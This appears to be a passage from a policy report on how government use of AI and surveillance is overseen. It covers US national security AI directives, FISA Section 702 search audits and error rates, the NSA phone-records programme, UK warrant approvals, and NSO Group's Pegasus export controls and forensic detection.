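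The framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to profile, target or track people "based solely on their exercise of rights" such as free expression. They could not let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim or remove the human from decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained staff in charge. An agency that profiled the journalist solely because of critical reporting would have broken the first ban. However, agencies could get around that ban because it said "solely", and an analyst could often find a second reason, such as the journalist's foreign contacts.

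Agencies could use AI for other risky purposes if they met certain conditions. These "high-impact" uses included classifying someone as a national security threat when that could affect their liberty or job. Before any high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. Someone who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it, though only "to the extent practicable". Agencies also had to give staff a protected way to report misuse.

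Each agency had to list its high-impact uses of AI every year and send the list to the president's national security adviser. The list described types of use and their risks, not individual requests. An overseer could learn from it that an agency used a model to identify threats, but would need a usage log, which the framework did not expressly require, to find a request to profile a journalist.

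An agency's chief AI officer could waive the conditions for a particular system, though not the outright bans, for up to a year at a time. The officer had to explain in writing why compliance would increase the risks, gravely damage national security or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate this power and had three days to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser. Departments had to publish the number of waivers every year, and privacy officers had to describe the waivers in the reports to Congress required by a 2007 law. No later American executive text discussed here requires such thorough reporting of exemptions.

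The framework's weakness was that agencies checked their own compliance. The chief AI officer was supposed to promote AI within the agency, remove barriers to it, grant the waivers and monitor compliance. Privacy and civil liberties officers also provided oversight, but they reported to the head of the agency or the principal deputy. According to a footnote, nobody could enforce the framework in court.

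### "Any lawful use" as a standard term

Hegseth took a very different view of risk in the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memo of 9 January. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). This term was therefore already department policy for every supplier when Anthropic refused it in February.

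In the memo, Hegseth also told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. He included testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Under the 2024 framework, an official had to justify each waiver with a written assessment of the specific system. Hegseth did not require the board to write such assessments or to report its waivers to Congress. Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's blog, suggests that the department may implement its legal duties on AI in a way that "favors speed and fewer constraints on use".

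Hegseth's memo requires the Pentagon's digital and AI office to arrange for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. The office must also track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The department will use these metrics to decide which projects to fund. Some of the underlying records might also reveal misuse, but the memo does not require anyone to look for it.

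The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, proposed a similar term for its own contracts in March 2026. Its draft clause would give the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose, and would stop a system from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. This would extend the Pentagon's position beyond the military to agencies that handle benefits, taxes and immigration. An agency could enforce the clause against a developer, but the clause would not give anyone new power to check how the agency used the model.

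### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance, which also ended the framework's bans on certain uses, its inventories and its waiver counts. The memorandum keeps the general commitments to testing, human accountability and respect for the law.

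The memorandum forbids national security agencies from developing or using AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This protects the journalist less than the 2024 ban did, which applied to profiling people solely for exercising their rights, whether or not a surveillance law prohibited it. The new surveillance ban depends on what other laws and authorities allow, so it has the same gap for purchased data that Amodei complained about.

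In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that Trump refers to the privacy of "American citizens" when the relevant protections also cover many noncitizens. The objection is fair, though the memorandum separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution, which also protects noncitizens in the United States. EPIC's more serious complaint is that agencies no longer have a framework for protecting these rights.

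Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations. In Bovens's terms, this identifies the actors but no forum outside their own chain of command. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and correct them. An agency would probably need some form of log to do that, but the memorandum gives no inspector general, court or congressional committee a right to see it.

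#### Ending contracts with suppliers

Trump's rules require agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could affect OpenAI's safety stack, because a classifier that stops a request might count as blocking the system unless the government has approved the classifier.

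As far as the law permits, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This requirement covers subcontractors, so it could apply to a developer that supplies its model through another company. *Harden It or Ship It?*, an analysis by the law firm Ward & Berry, points out that this turns broad policy language into a potentially serious contract remedy.

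The order's termination clause does not mention usage restrictions, though many commentators describe the order as a command to drop companies that restrict government use. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quotes Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, as saying there is "no other interpretation" than that the order came from the Anthropic dispute. He is probably right about the motive, but read literally, the clause would also cover a company that repeatedly helped an agency carry out unlawful surveillance. That reading is unlikely to matter much, because the agency head who decides whether to end the contract would also be responsible for the surveillance.

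Trump's waivers let an agency keep a supplier that it would otherwise have to drop, if the relationship is necessary for national security. Each waiver lasts at most one year, and the agency head must personally report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. No one is required to publish the number of waivers or tell Congress about them. Breaking Defense suggests that the waivers allow the National Security Agency to keep using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Biden's waivers instead let an agency skip a safeguard.

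#### Arguments for and against the memorandum

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* argues that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, gives a better defence of the directive in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where he and Horowitz assess it separately. Nguyen argues that the government relies on technology it did not design and cannot replicate, so it needs contract terms, several competing suppliers and its own testing to protect itself. That is a good reason to prevent a company from switching off a system in wartime, but a weaker reason to remove the rules on how agencies treat the public, because those rules have little to do with dependence on suppliers.

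Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, sees more continuity than change. He approves of the emphasis on a human chain of command but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it. He is largely right about the principles but less right about the procedures, because a promise to hold commanders accountable is much harder to check without an inventory, a list of banned uses or a count of waivers.

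Some of these procedures could return. Trump ordered officials to issue a governance policy for national security systems, including reporting requirements, within 90 days (by 3 September). Where appropriate, the policy should follow the White House budget office (OMB) rules for civilian agencies, which still require inventories and extra safeguards for high-impact uses. The details will also matter for suppliers. Tillipman told Breaking Defense that the administration would have to put the memorandum into effect contract by contract, and that she was waiting to see how the termination power looked "in a clause".

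### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The 2024 framework left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon policy, which remained in force after the framework ended. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each attack, because the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

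Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official at the first stage is the under secretary for research and engineering, so Michael's office must judge new weapons while also running the board that removes barriers to AI. Because the directive is a non-statutory requirement, the board could apparently waive parts of it under the wording of Hegseth's memo, though there is no public evidence that it has.

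Some weapons do not need this review, mainly operator-supervised defensive systems that attack objects rather than people, for example to protect a ship from a wave of missiles. Programme managers should document why an exception applies, which gives auditors a record to check. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported when the Pentagon revised the policy.

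The directive is less useful for general-purpose AI because it excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. A language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve may therefore fall outside it, even if the officer accepts nearly every suggestion. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system, and says this would require a new definition.

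Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that this was enough time for modest changes but not for an overhaul. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged the department to tighten its definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. A Senate committee has proposed putting the "human judgment" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

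### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has much stricter AI rules for companies and public bodies, but Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public or a private body. The exclusion exists partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

Whether the Act applies depends more on the purpose of the use than on the product. A developer that sells the same model to hospitals and an intelligence service must meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product, but the Act does not govern what the intelligence service does with the model. The Act would cover a police force that profiled the journalist in an ordinary criminal investigation, but not an intelligence service that compiled the same profile for national security reasons.

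The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. States also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. That condition has some value because most European states are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights. But the journalist would first have to learn of the profile, and the state need not report the activity under the convention.

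The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and relies on the defence ministry's internal rules. In a 2022 policy, the ministry adopted five ethical principles and opposed weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as flexible as the American one. In November 2024 the ministry published a more detailed directive, JSP 936, which requires ethical risk assessments and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The ministry's ethics panel includes outside experts but can only advise.

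### Who checks compliance

The table lists the checks that each text creates. Courts, legislatures and inspectors general may have other powers under general law.

| Rule | Who checks the government's use | Is the checker independent of the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden framework, 2024 (revoked) | Chief AI officers and privacy officers | Partly: separate from the operators, but under the same agency head |
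| Hegseth's memo, January 2026 | Senior Pentagon officials, who receive progress reports | No |
| GSA draft clause, March 2026 | Nobody: the agency checks the supplier | No |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Commanders and agency heads | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Senior officials, Pentagon lawyers and the director of operational testing | Partly: the testing director is separate from the weapons programmes and reports to Congress, but works for the defence secretary |
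| EU AI Act | Nobody, for excluded uses | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Nobody for defence, or for national security uses that a state leaves out | No |
| UK defence rules | Officers within the ministry, with advice from the ethics panel | No: the panel's outside members cannot block a use |

An internal checker can still be useful. A privacy officer has clearance to read secret files and may hear about a problem long before a court does. But when the head of the agency wants the profile, the officer has to challenge a superior and may have nowhere else to take the complaint.

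Congress could provide some independent oversight by questioning suppliers directly, but Trump has made that harder. On 20 November 2026 he ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency "immediately" when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep internal advice confidential. The order also covers subcontractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarizes the order alongside its *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). If a committee asked OpenAI what its engineers had seen inside the military, the Pentagon would learn of the request at once and could tell the company to withhold some of its emails.

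## Signals-intelligence oversight: what audits and error counts show

Most of the executive branch's rules on AI leave agencies to check themselves. Signals-intelligence agencies, which intercept communications, have had outside checks for almost fifty years. A special court approves some of their programmes, committees of Congress question them in secret, and auditors check logs of their searches and count the mistakes. The records of this oversight are probably the best evidence of how usage logs, audits and legislative review perform when the public can't watch.

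### Why Congress created a court and two committees

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and uncovered decades of abuse. The FBI had bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms, the CIA had opened Americans' mail, and telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency (NSA) copies of millions of private telegrams. The NSA had also kept a watch list of Americans whose communications it wanted to find. Names on the list, made public decades later, include the newspaper columnists Tom Wicker and Art Buchwald, and Church himself.

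The few members of Congress who were supposed to supervise the agencies had asked them very little. The Senate therefore set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a court that meets in secret to rule on national security surveillance. The agencies now had permanent forums, in Bovens's sense, whose members could see secret files and withhold permission or money.

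### How Section 702 works

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. If a journalist exchanges emails with a foreign official whom the NSA is watching, the agencies may collect and use those emails. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, explains how.

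The court approves the programme for up to a year at a time. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence describe the kinds of intelligence they want and submit rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. The judges check these rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and consider how well the agencies followed the previous ones. They sometimes refuse approval. In February 2025 the court rejected a plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the rules for the NSA and CIA did not spell out a stricter test for information about Americans. It approved the plan in April, after the government added the test.

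The judges do not approve individual targets. An NSA analyst chooses a phone number or email address and records why its user is probably a foreigner abroad with useful intelligence. Justice Department lawyers later review each of the NSA's choices. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024.

Once the NSA targets the official, it also receives the journalist's side of the correspondence. "Minimisation" rules limit how agencies may use, keep and share this material. An intelligence report would normally replace the journalist's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", but officials who receive the report can ask for the name if they need it.

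The FBI can then search its share of the data for the journalist's name without a warrant. That share covers only about 3% of the targets. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts and be no broader than necessary. Before searching for an American (under these rules, this includes permanent residents and US companies), an FBI employee must write down those facts and normally get a lawyer's approval. A search for a journalist also needs approval from the FBI's deputy director. The FBI must record the search term, the date, the employee who ran the search and the written reason.

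The Justice Department's National Security Division audits these records and must report every violation it finds to the court. Congress also receives reports. In April 2024 Congress ordered the department to audit all searches the FBI labels as searches for an American, rather than just a sample of them.

### Improper searches from 2016 to 2021

Auditors found few problems in the first years. From about 2016 they noticed a growing number of improper searches, many by FBI employees who misunderstood the standard. Some of these employees ran "batch jobs", which search for many names at once using a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

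In 2018 the court held that the FBI's practices broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. One problem was that the FBI, unlike the other agencies, did not make its employees explain their searches for Americans in writing. The FBI introduced written reasons in 2019 but let employees pick one from a drop-down menu. In 2021 the court questioned whether a menu choice was a statement of facts, and the FBI switched to free text. The judges also wrote that it "strains credulity" to report that the FBI went three months without searching for Americans purely to find evidence of a crime.

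The DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists improper FBI searches from 2020 and 2021, including searches for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the Capitol attack, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers concluded that only eight of the terms in the donor search had strong enough links to foreign influence to justify their use.

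The best-known total comes from an April 2022 court opinion that the government released in May 2023. News organisations reported from it that the FBI had made roughly 278,000 improper searches over several years. This number counts searches rather than people, and the donor search alone could account for 19,000 of them. It is probably incomplete, because auditors at the time reviewed only some of the FBI's searches. For these reasons, dividing it by a yearly total of searches would not give an error rate.

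A change to the software probably did as much as any new rule to reduce these errors. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the employee excluded it, so some employees broke the rules without knowing they had searched the data. The FBI reversed the default that summer and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs. Auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, when the FBI extended the approval rule to all batch jobs, auditors have found two batch jobs that did not meet the standard.

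The oversight system eventually worked, but it took about six years to get from the first signs of trouble to clear improvement, and the court kept approving the programme while it pressed for changes. Without a log of each search, the auditors could not have found the pattern, and the judges would have had only the FBI's assurances to rely on.

### What the yearly counts measure

The reported number of FBI searches for Americans has fallen sharply since 2021, partly because the counting method changed. The older totals in the table come from *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article that cites ODNI. The rest come from ODNI's latest report and an official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

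| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans | How the FBI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3.4 million | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | About 204,000 | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term once |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term once |

The FBI counted both years in the same way, so the fall from 3.4 million to 204,000 is real. However, the 2021 total was unusually high because about 1.9 million searches came from an investigation in which the FBI looked for possible victims of foreign hackers attacking US infrastructure. Without those searches, the total would still have fallen by about 86%. Much of that fall probably came from the new default setting, which prevented many accidental searches for Americans but did not require FBI staff to show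 better judgement.

The two totals for 2022 differ only because the FBI counted searches differently. The new method removes repeated terms, which cut the reported total by about 40% without any change in what employees had done. The change in method also makes it easy to confuse two reported declines, a 94% fall between 2021 and 2022 under the old method and a 94% fall between 2022 and 2025 under the new one.

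The method has not changed since 2022, so the later decline is also real. But the decline is not necessarily an improvement. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that employees might now be avoiding searches they should run and could miss a threat. The office also found that an advanced filtering tool in the FBI's main search system had generated searches that the FBI did not track. Untracked searches are missing from both the yearly count and the audits, so the lowest figures may be somewhat too low.

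ODNI says that searches "increased slightly" in 2025, while Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) emphasises the percentage. Both descriptions are defensible, since an increase of 1,895 searches is large compared with the 2024 total and tiny compared with the 2021 total.

Other agencies count differently. When the NSA searches the content of messages, it reports the number of American names or addresses it has approved as search terms, even if no analyst uses them. When it searches only metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, it counts each search. Ten searches for the journalist's email address could count as one if they covered content, or as ten if they covered only metadata. A single case can also distort a total. The number of Americans whose names the NSA revealed to other agencies on request rose from 12,873 in 2024 to 24,487 in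 2025, an increase ODNI attributes to one report about foreign cyber attacks.

### Error rates

Error rates are more useful than totals, which can fall simply because the FBI searches less. A 2023 FBI audit found that 96% of sampled searches met the standard after the reforms of 2021 and 2022, up from 82% before. The Justice Department later audited every search that the FBI labelled as a search for an American between 20 April 2024 and 20 April 2025. It found 127 violations in about 9,089 searches, including repeats, a compliance rate of 98.6%. The official fact sheet gives a more recent rate of 98.9%.

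Most of the 127 violations were fairly minor. In 37 cases the employee mistyped the search term, and in 13 the search was too broad, usually because the employee forgot a filter that a lawyer had approved. Another 49 searches lacked a lawyer's approval, and three lacked an adequate written reason. Only 18, or about 0.2% of total searches, lacked enough facts to justify them, which is the closest category to what most people would mean by an unjustified search.

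The remaining seven bear directly on the journalist's case. An FBI employee marked seven searches on the approval form as involving the news media, which meant the deputy director had to approve them. The lawyer who reviewed the form did not remind the employee of this requirement, and the employee ran the searches without that approval and did not label them as sensitive in the system. The auditors caught this because they were reading every search, and they could easily have missed it with a small sample.

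Mislabelled searches are harder to catch because the full audit covers only searches that the FBI has marked as being for Americans. Auditors sampled searches marked as foreign and found that 66 of them, or 0.6%, were for Americans. One employee with outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of these. Most of the samples came from 19 FBI offices and covered 60 to 90 days, so the full audit might miss a few hundred searches for Americans in a year at those offices alone. Labelling has still improved greatly since 2021, when auditors found more than 60,000 errors.

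The auditors are only partly independent. The National Security Division belongs to the same department as the FBI, and the inspector general's office relied on the division's legal judgements instead of checking individual searches itself. The FBI and the division have also disagreed about what counts as a violation, so an error rate depends on whose reading of the rules the auditors apply. EPIC's *DOJ report highlights disagreements between FBI, DOJ on key FISA processes* (2022) describes an earlier finding that FBI lawyers and the division often differed over basic definitions, and that poor communication delayed reports to the court.

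The FBI's internal audit office has long had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of another division and lose its senior post. The public can check little of the office's work. In October 2025 a Washington think tank sued over the Justice Department's refusal to release records of an FBI audit of Section 702 (Dreid, 2025, *DC Think Tank Says It Wants FBI FISA Compliance Docs*).

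Even so, these audits are much stronger than the usual alternative of asking staff to report their own mistakes. The FBI, for example, relies on its staff to report violations of the rules for "assessments", early inquiries that it can open before it has evidence of a crime. The bureau told Congress's audit office that this method probably undercounts violations (GAO, 2026).

### The phone-records programme

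Section 702 audits depend on a log that outsiders can read. When the NSA collected phone records in bulk, the court and the committees relied much more on what the agency told them.

From 2006 the court approved orders that required phone companies to give the NSA records of nearly all calls in the United States. The records included numbers, times and durations but not what people said. The court allowed the NSA to search them only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. The agency had described the list inaccurately to the court for almost three years. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that a critical part of the rules had "never functioned effectively".

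The court tightened the rules for several months and then restored the NSA's access. It did both in secret, after hearing only from the government. Walton later explained that the court could not investigate violations itself and had to rely on the information it received. The intelligence committees knew about the programme, but their members could not discuss it in public. When Senator Ron Wyden asked at an open hearing in March 2013 whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, the director of national intelligence said no.

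Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents about the programme to journalists that June. The programme's legal position changed quickly once people outside government could challenge it. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that the statute did not provide an adequate basis for the programme. It also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled against the programme in 2015, and Congress ended it that year.

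Congress also made it easier for the surveillance court to hear from outside lawyers. This proved important for Section 702, because outside lawyers proposed in 2018 that FBI employees explain their searches in writing. Even diligent judges may not think of the right question if they hear only from the agency.

### Britain's double approval

The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires two approvals for individual warrants. A minister must decide that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. In urgent cases, the commissioner reviews the decision afterwards. This is stricter than Section 702, under which judges approve general rules and agency staff choose the targets.

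The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads these judges, also sends inspectors to the agencies and police forces and publishes a yearly report on their errors. Some reports describe how police misread an internet address and searched an innocent person's home. The commissioner must tell the victim of a serious error if that is in the public interest. In the United States, the FBI generally has to tell members of Congress when it searches surveillance data for them, but it does not have to tell journalists when it searches for them.

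These arrangements still missed a serious breach at MI5, the domestic security service. MI5 had copied intercepted material into a computer system without proper control over who could see it, how many copies existed or when staff would delete them. MI5 officials had known of serious problems for years before the agency told the commissioner in early 2019, and the commissioner found that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about the agencies, ruled that the failings went back to late 2014 and that the Home Office should have asked more questions.

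During those years, ministers approved warrants on the understanding that MI5 had adequate safeguards, as did judges once their approval was also required. The judges' approval added no protection on this point because it relied on the same assurance from MI5. Inspectors might have discovered the problem if they had examined the computer system closely. The consequences for MI5 were mild because the tribunal did not cancel the warrants or order the agency to delete the data.

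### The privacy board and the lapse of Section 702

The American privacy board that had examined the phone-records programme lost most of its members in January 2025. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten received emails asking them to resign within two days, and that the White House dismissed them when they did not. Fox News reported that President Trump also removed the third Democrat, leaving one Republican on the board. Lawfare warned that without a quorum the board could not begin investigations or issue reports.

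The board reported in September 2025 that the intelligence agencies had updated their privacy policies as a 2022 executive order required. The finding may be correct, but it is less reassuring because the president had recently removed the board's Democratic members.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and their case went to Judge Walton, who had criticised the NSA in 2009. He ruled for them in May 2025, writing that unlimited power to remove members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the government's appeal. The panel included Judges Katsas and Rao, who later formed the majority against Anthropic.

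Congress gives Section 702 an expiry date so that it has to review the programme every few years, and it used the 2018 and 2024 renewals to add rules on searches. The latest deadline was in April 2026. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one, so Congress extended the law to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). The House approved a three-year renewal with tougher criminal penalties for abuse (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026), but the two chambers could agree only on another extension, to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

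Congress missed that deadline after talks collapsed over an appointment by President Trump. The lapse was the first since 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). Collection continued because, as the Brennan Center explains, the court's approval of 17 March 2026 remains valid until March 2027 even though the law has expired. In 2008, Yahoo refused to hand over data under a similar provision, and the court ordered it to comply. Some lawmakers fear that companies will try again, but McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expect such challenges to fail.

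*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by 18 November Congress had not settled whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Intelligence officials warned that delay would endanger lives. More than 25 civil society groups replied that Congress should not add the renewal to the defence bill without a proper debate. They want agencies to get a court order before searching for Americans' private communications, and they want Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data from brokers.

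An expiry date gives legislators a reason to review a programme, but the threat of expiry is weak if the programme can continue for nine months after the law expires. The legal duty to audit every search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026, almost a year before the court's approval runs out. The Justice Department can continue the audits voluntarily, as its Office of the Inspector General urged. A better law would require the audits for as long as anyone can search the data.

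### What carries over to AI

An AI system connected to an agency's databases could repeat the FBI's mistake with default settings. If an analyst asked for everything known about a journalist, the system might search protected data the analyst never meant to use. The FBI's solution would work here too, with the system leaving out sensitive data unless the analyst chooses to include it. The agency would also have to make sure every search the AI runs is logged, since the FBI's filtering tool shows how easily a new feature can create untracked searches.

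Written reasons for searches may be less useful when analysts can use AI to write them. The FBI replaced a menu of reasons with a free-text field so that its employees had to think about the facts. A language model could write a plausible reason for any search in seconds, and an auditor would find it hard to tell whether a person had thought about the facts. The agency could require analysts to identify the evidence behind each search, which an auditor could then look up.

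Scale is a harder problem. Justice Department lawyers could read all 9,089 searches from one year. If one in ten of the three million potential users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal, made one request each working day, they would produce about 75 million requests a year. Auditors would have to rely on samples and automated checks, which are more likely than a full review to miss a handful of improper requests about a journalist. They could still read every request in a few sensitive categories, as long as the system labeled those requests correctly.

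Section 702 auditors also apply a clear standard, which is that every search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. An AI system may translate a document, write software, plan a supply route and suggest a target on the same day, and no single test fits all these uses. Without a scope limit for each kind of work, two auditors could read the same log and disagree about which requests were violations. The FBI and the Justice Department disagreed in this way for years over a much simpler rule.

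The rules for Section 702 also apply only to Section 702 data. If an FBI employee instead gives a model the journalist's location records, bought from a broker, the rules do not require written reasons, the deputy director's approval or reports to the court.

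## Spyware exports: licences, forensic findings and inquiries

Section 702 auditors could find the FBI's mistakes because they could read its search logs. A company that sells spyware to a foreign state usually can't read the buyer's logs, so it relies on an export licence before the sale and the buyer's assurances afterwards. The best-documented spyware is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It can infect a phone without any action by the owner, then read messages, report the phone's location and switch on its microphone and camera. NSO's customers promise to use Pegasus only against crime and terrorism. Researchers, courts and parliaments have been investigating how well they kept that promise for about ten years.

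### The promised controls

Sunray (2024), NSO's general counsel, testified about the company's controls in a Thai court, where the activist Jatupat Boonpattararaksa was suing NSO. According to an unofficial translation, he said NSO had followed three rules since 2010: it sells only to governments and their agencies, it refuses governments it does not trust to use Pegasus properly, and it needs Israel's approval for each sale. An agency of the Israeli defence ministry examines the buyer's human rights record and grants a licence only if the buying government pledges to use the software solely to prevent crime and terrorism.

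NSO also gives each country a score out of 100, based on human rights, press freedom, governance and corruption. A score of 64 earns a B. The contract then sets the permitted purposes, and the software enforces some of the contract's limits. For example, a customer whose contract allows 10 authorisations has to ask NSO if it wants 12. A program can enforce a numerical limit or a geographic boundary fairly easily, but it can't determine whether the person behind a phone number is a drug trafficker or a reporter.

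Pegasus keeps an activity log at the customer's premises. Sunray said the customer cannot alter this log and NSO cannot read it without the customer's consent. When NSO suspects misuse, it asks the customer about the target and requests the warrant. If the customer denies targeting the person, NSO asks for the log. If the customer refuses to cooperate, NSO can use a "kill switch" to cut it off from the system. In theory, this gives NSO more power than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, which Anthropic could neither monitor nor shut down.

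NSO has rarely used this power. Sunray estimated that it had carried out about 100 investigations in 14 years and cut off customers in eight cases. TechCrunch's *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* puts the number of customers cut off at ten. Sunray thought NSO was the only company in the world that did this, although Paragon and Microsoft have since cut off state customers too. His account suggests that NSO investigates only after a press report, a complaint or a whistleblower's tip. This "fire alarm" oversight relies on someone noticing the abuse, yet NSO designed the tool so that the target would not notice it. When the activist's lawyer asked whether NSO had investigated the hacking of 35 Thai activists, Sunray would not say.

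### How researchers detect an infection

Most of the warnings have come from two groups outside government, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and Amnesty International's Security Lab. They copy a phone's backups and system records and look for traces of the spyware, such as programs with names that don't match the phone's normal software, records of the data those programs sent, and visits to web addresses that deliver Pegasus. One odd name proves little, but the evidence is much stronger if a message arrives from a suspicious account and, seconds later, the phone starts a program that researchers have already found on other infected phones. Amnesty published its method in 2021, along with free software that lets others repeat the tests.

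Researchers also scan the internet for servers that respond like known Pegasus servers. In September 2018 Citizen Lab wrote to NSO about suspected Pegasus operations in 45 countries. Scanning can reveal activity that no victim has reported, but the locations are approximate because a phone's traffic may pass through another country.

A positive test is strong evidence that a phone was infected, but a negative test is weak evidence that it is clean. Android phones keep fewer useful records than iPhones, old records disappear, and spyware can delete its own traces. A test also doesn't normally identify the customer. Researchers infer who the customer was from the choice of targets and from shared servers, and a judge may not accept that inference even if readers find it persuasive.

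The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* reports Citizen Lab's finding that Jatupat was one of at least 30 Thai activists whose devices were infected with spyware in 2020 and 2021. An expert paid by NSO concluded that the documents did not prove the accusation, and Sunray said he did not know whether the attackers had used Pegasus or another program. The court dismissed Jatupat's case in November 2024 for lack of evidence. The customer's log would probably have settled the question, but Jatupat had no right to see it.

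### The list of 50,000 numbers

In July 2021 Amnesty, the journalism non-profit Forbidden Stories and a group of news organisations reported on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. Reporters matched more than 1,000 of the numbers to people, including at least 180 journalists.

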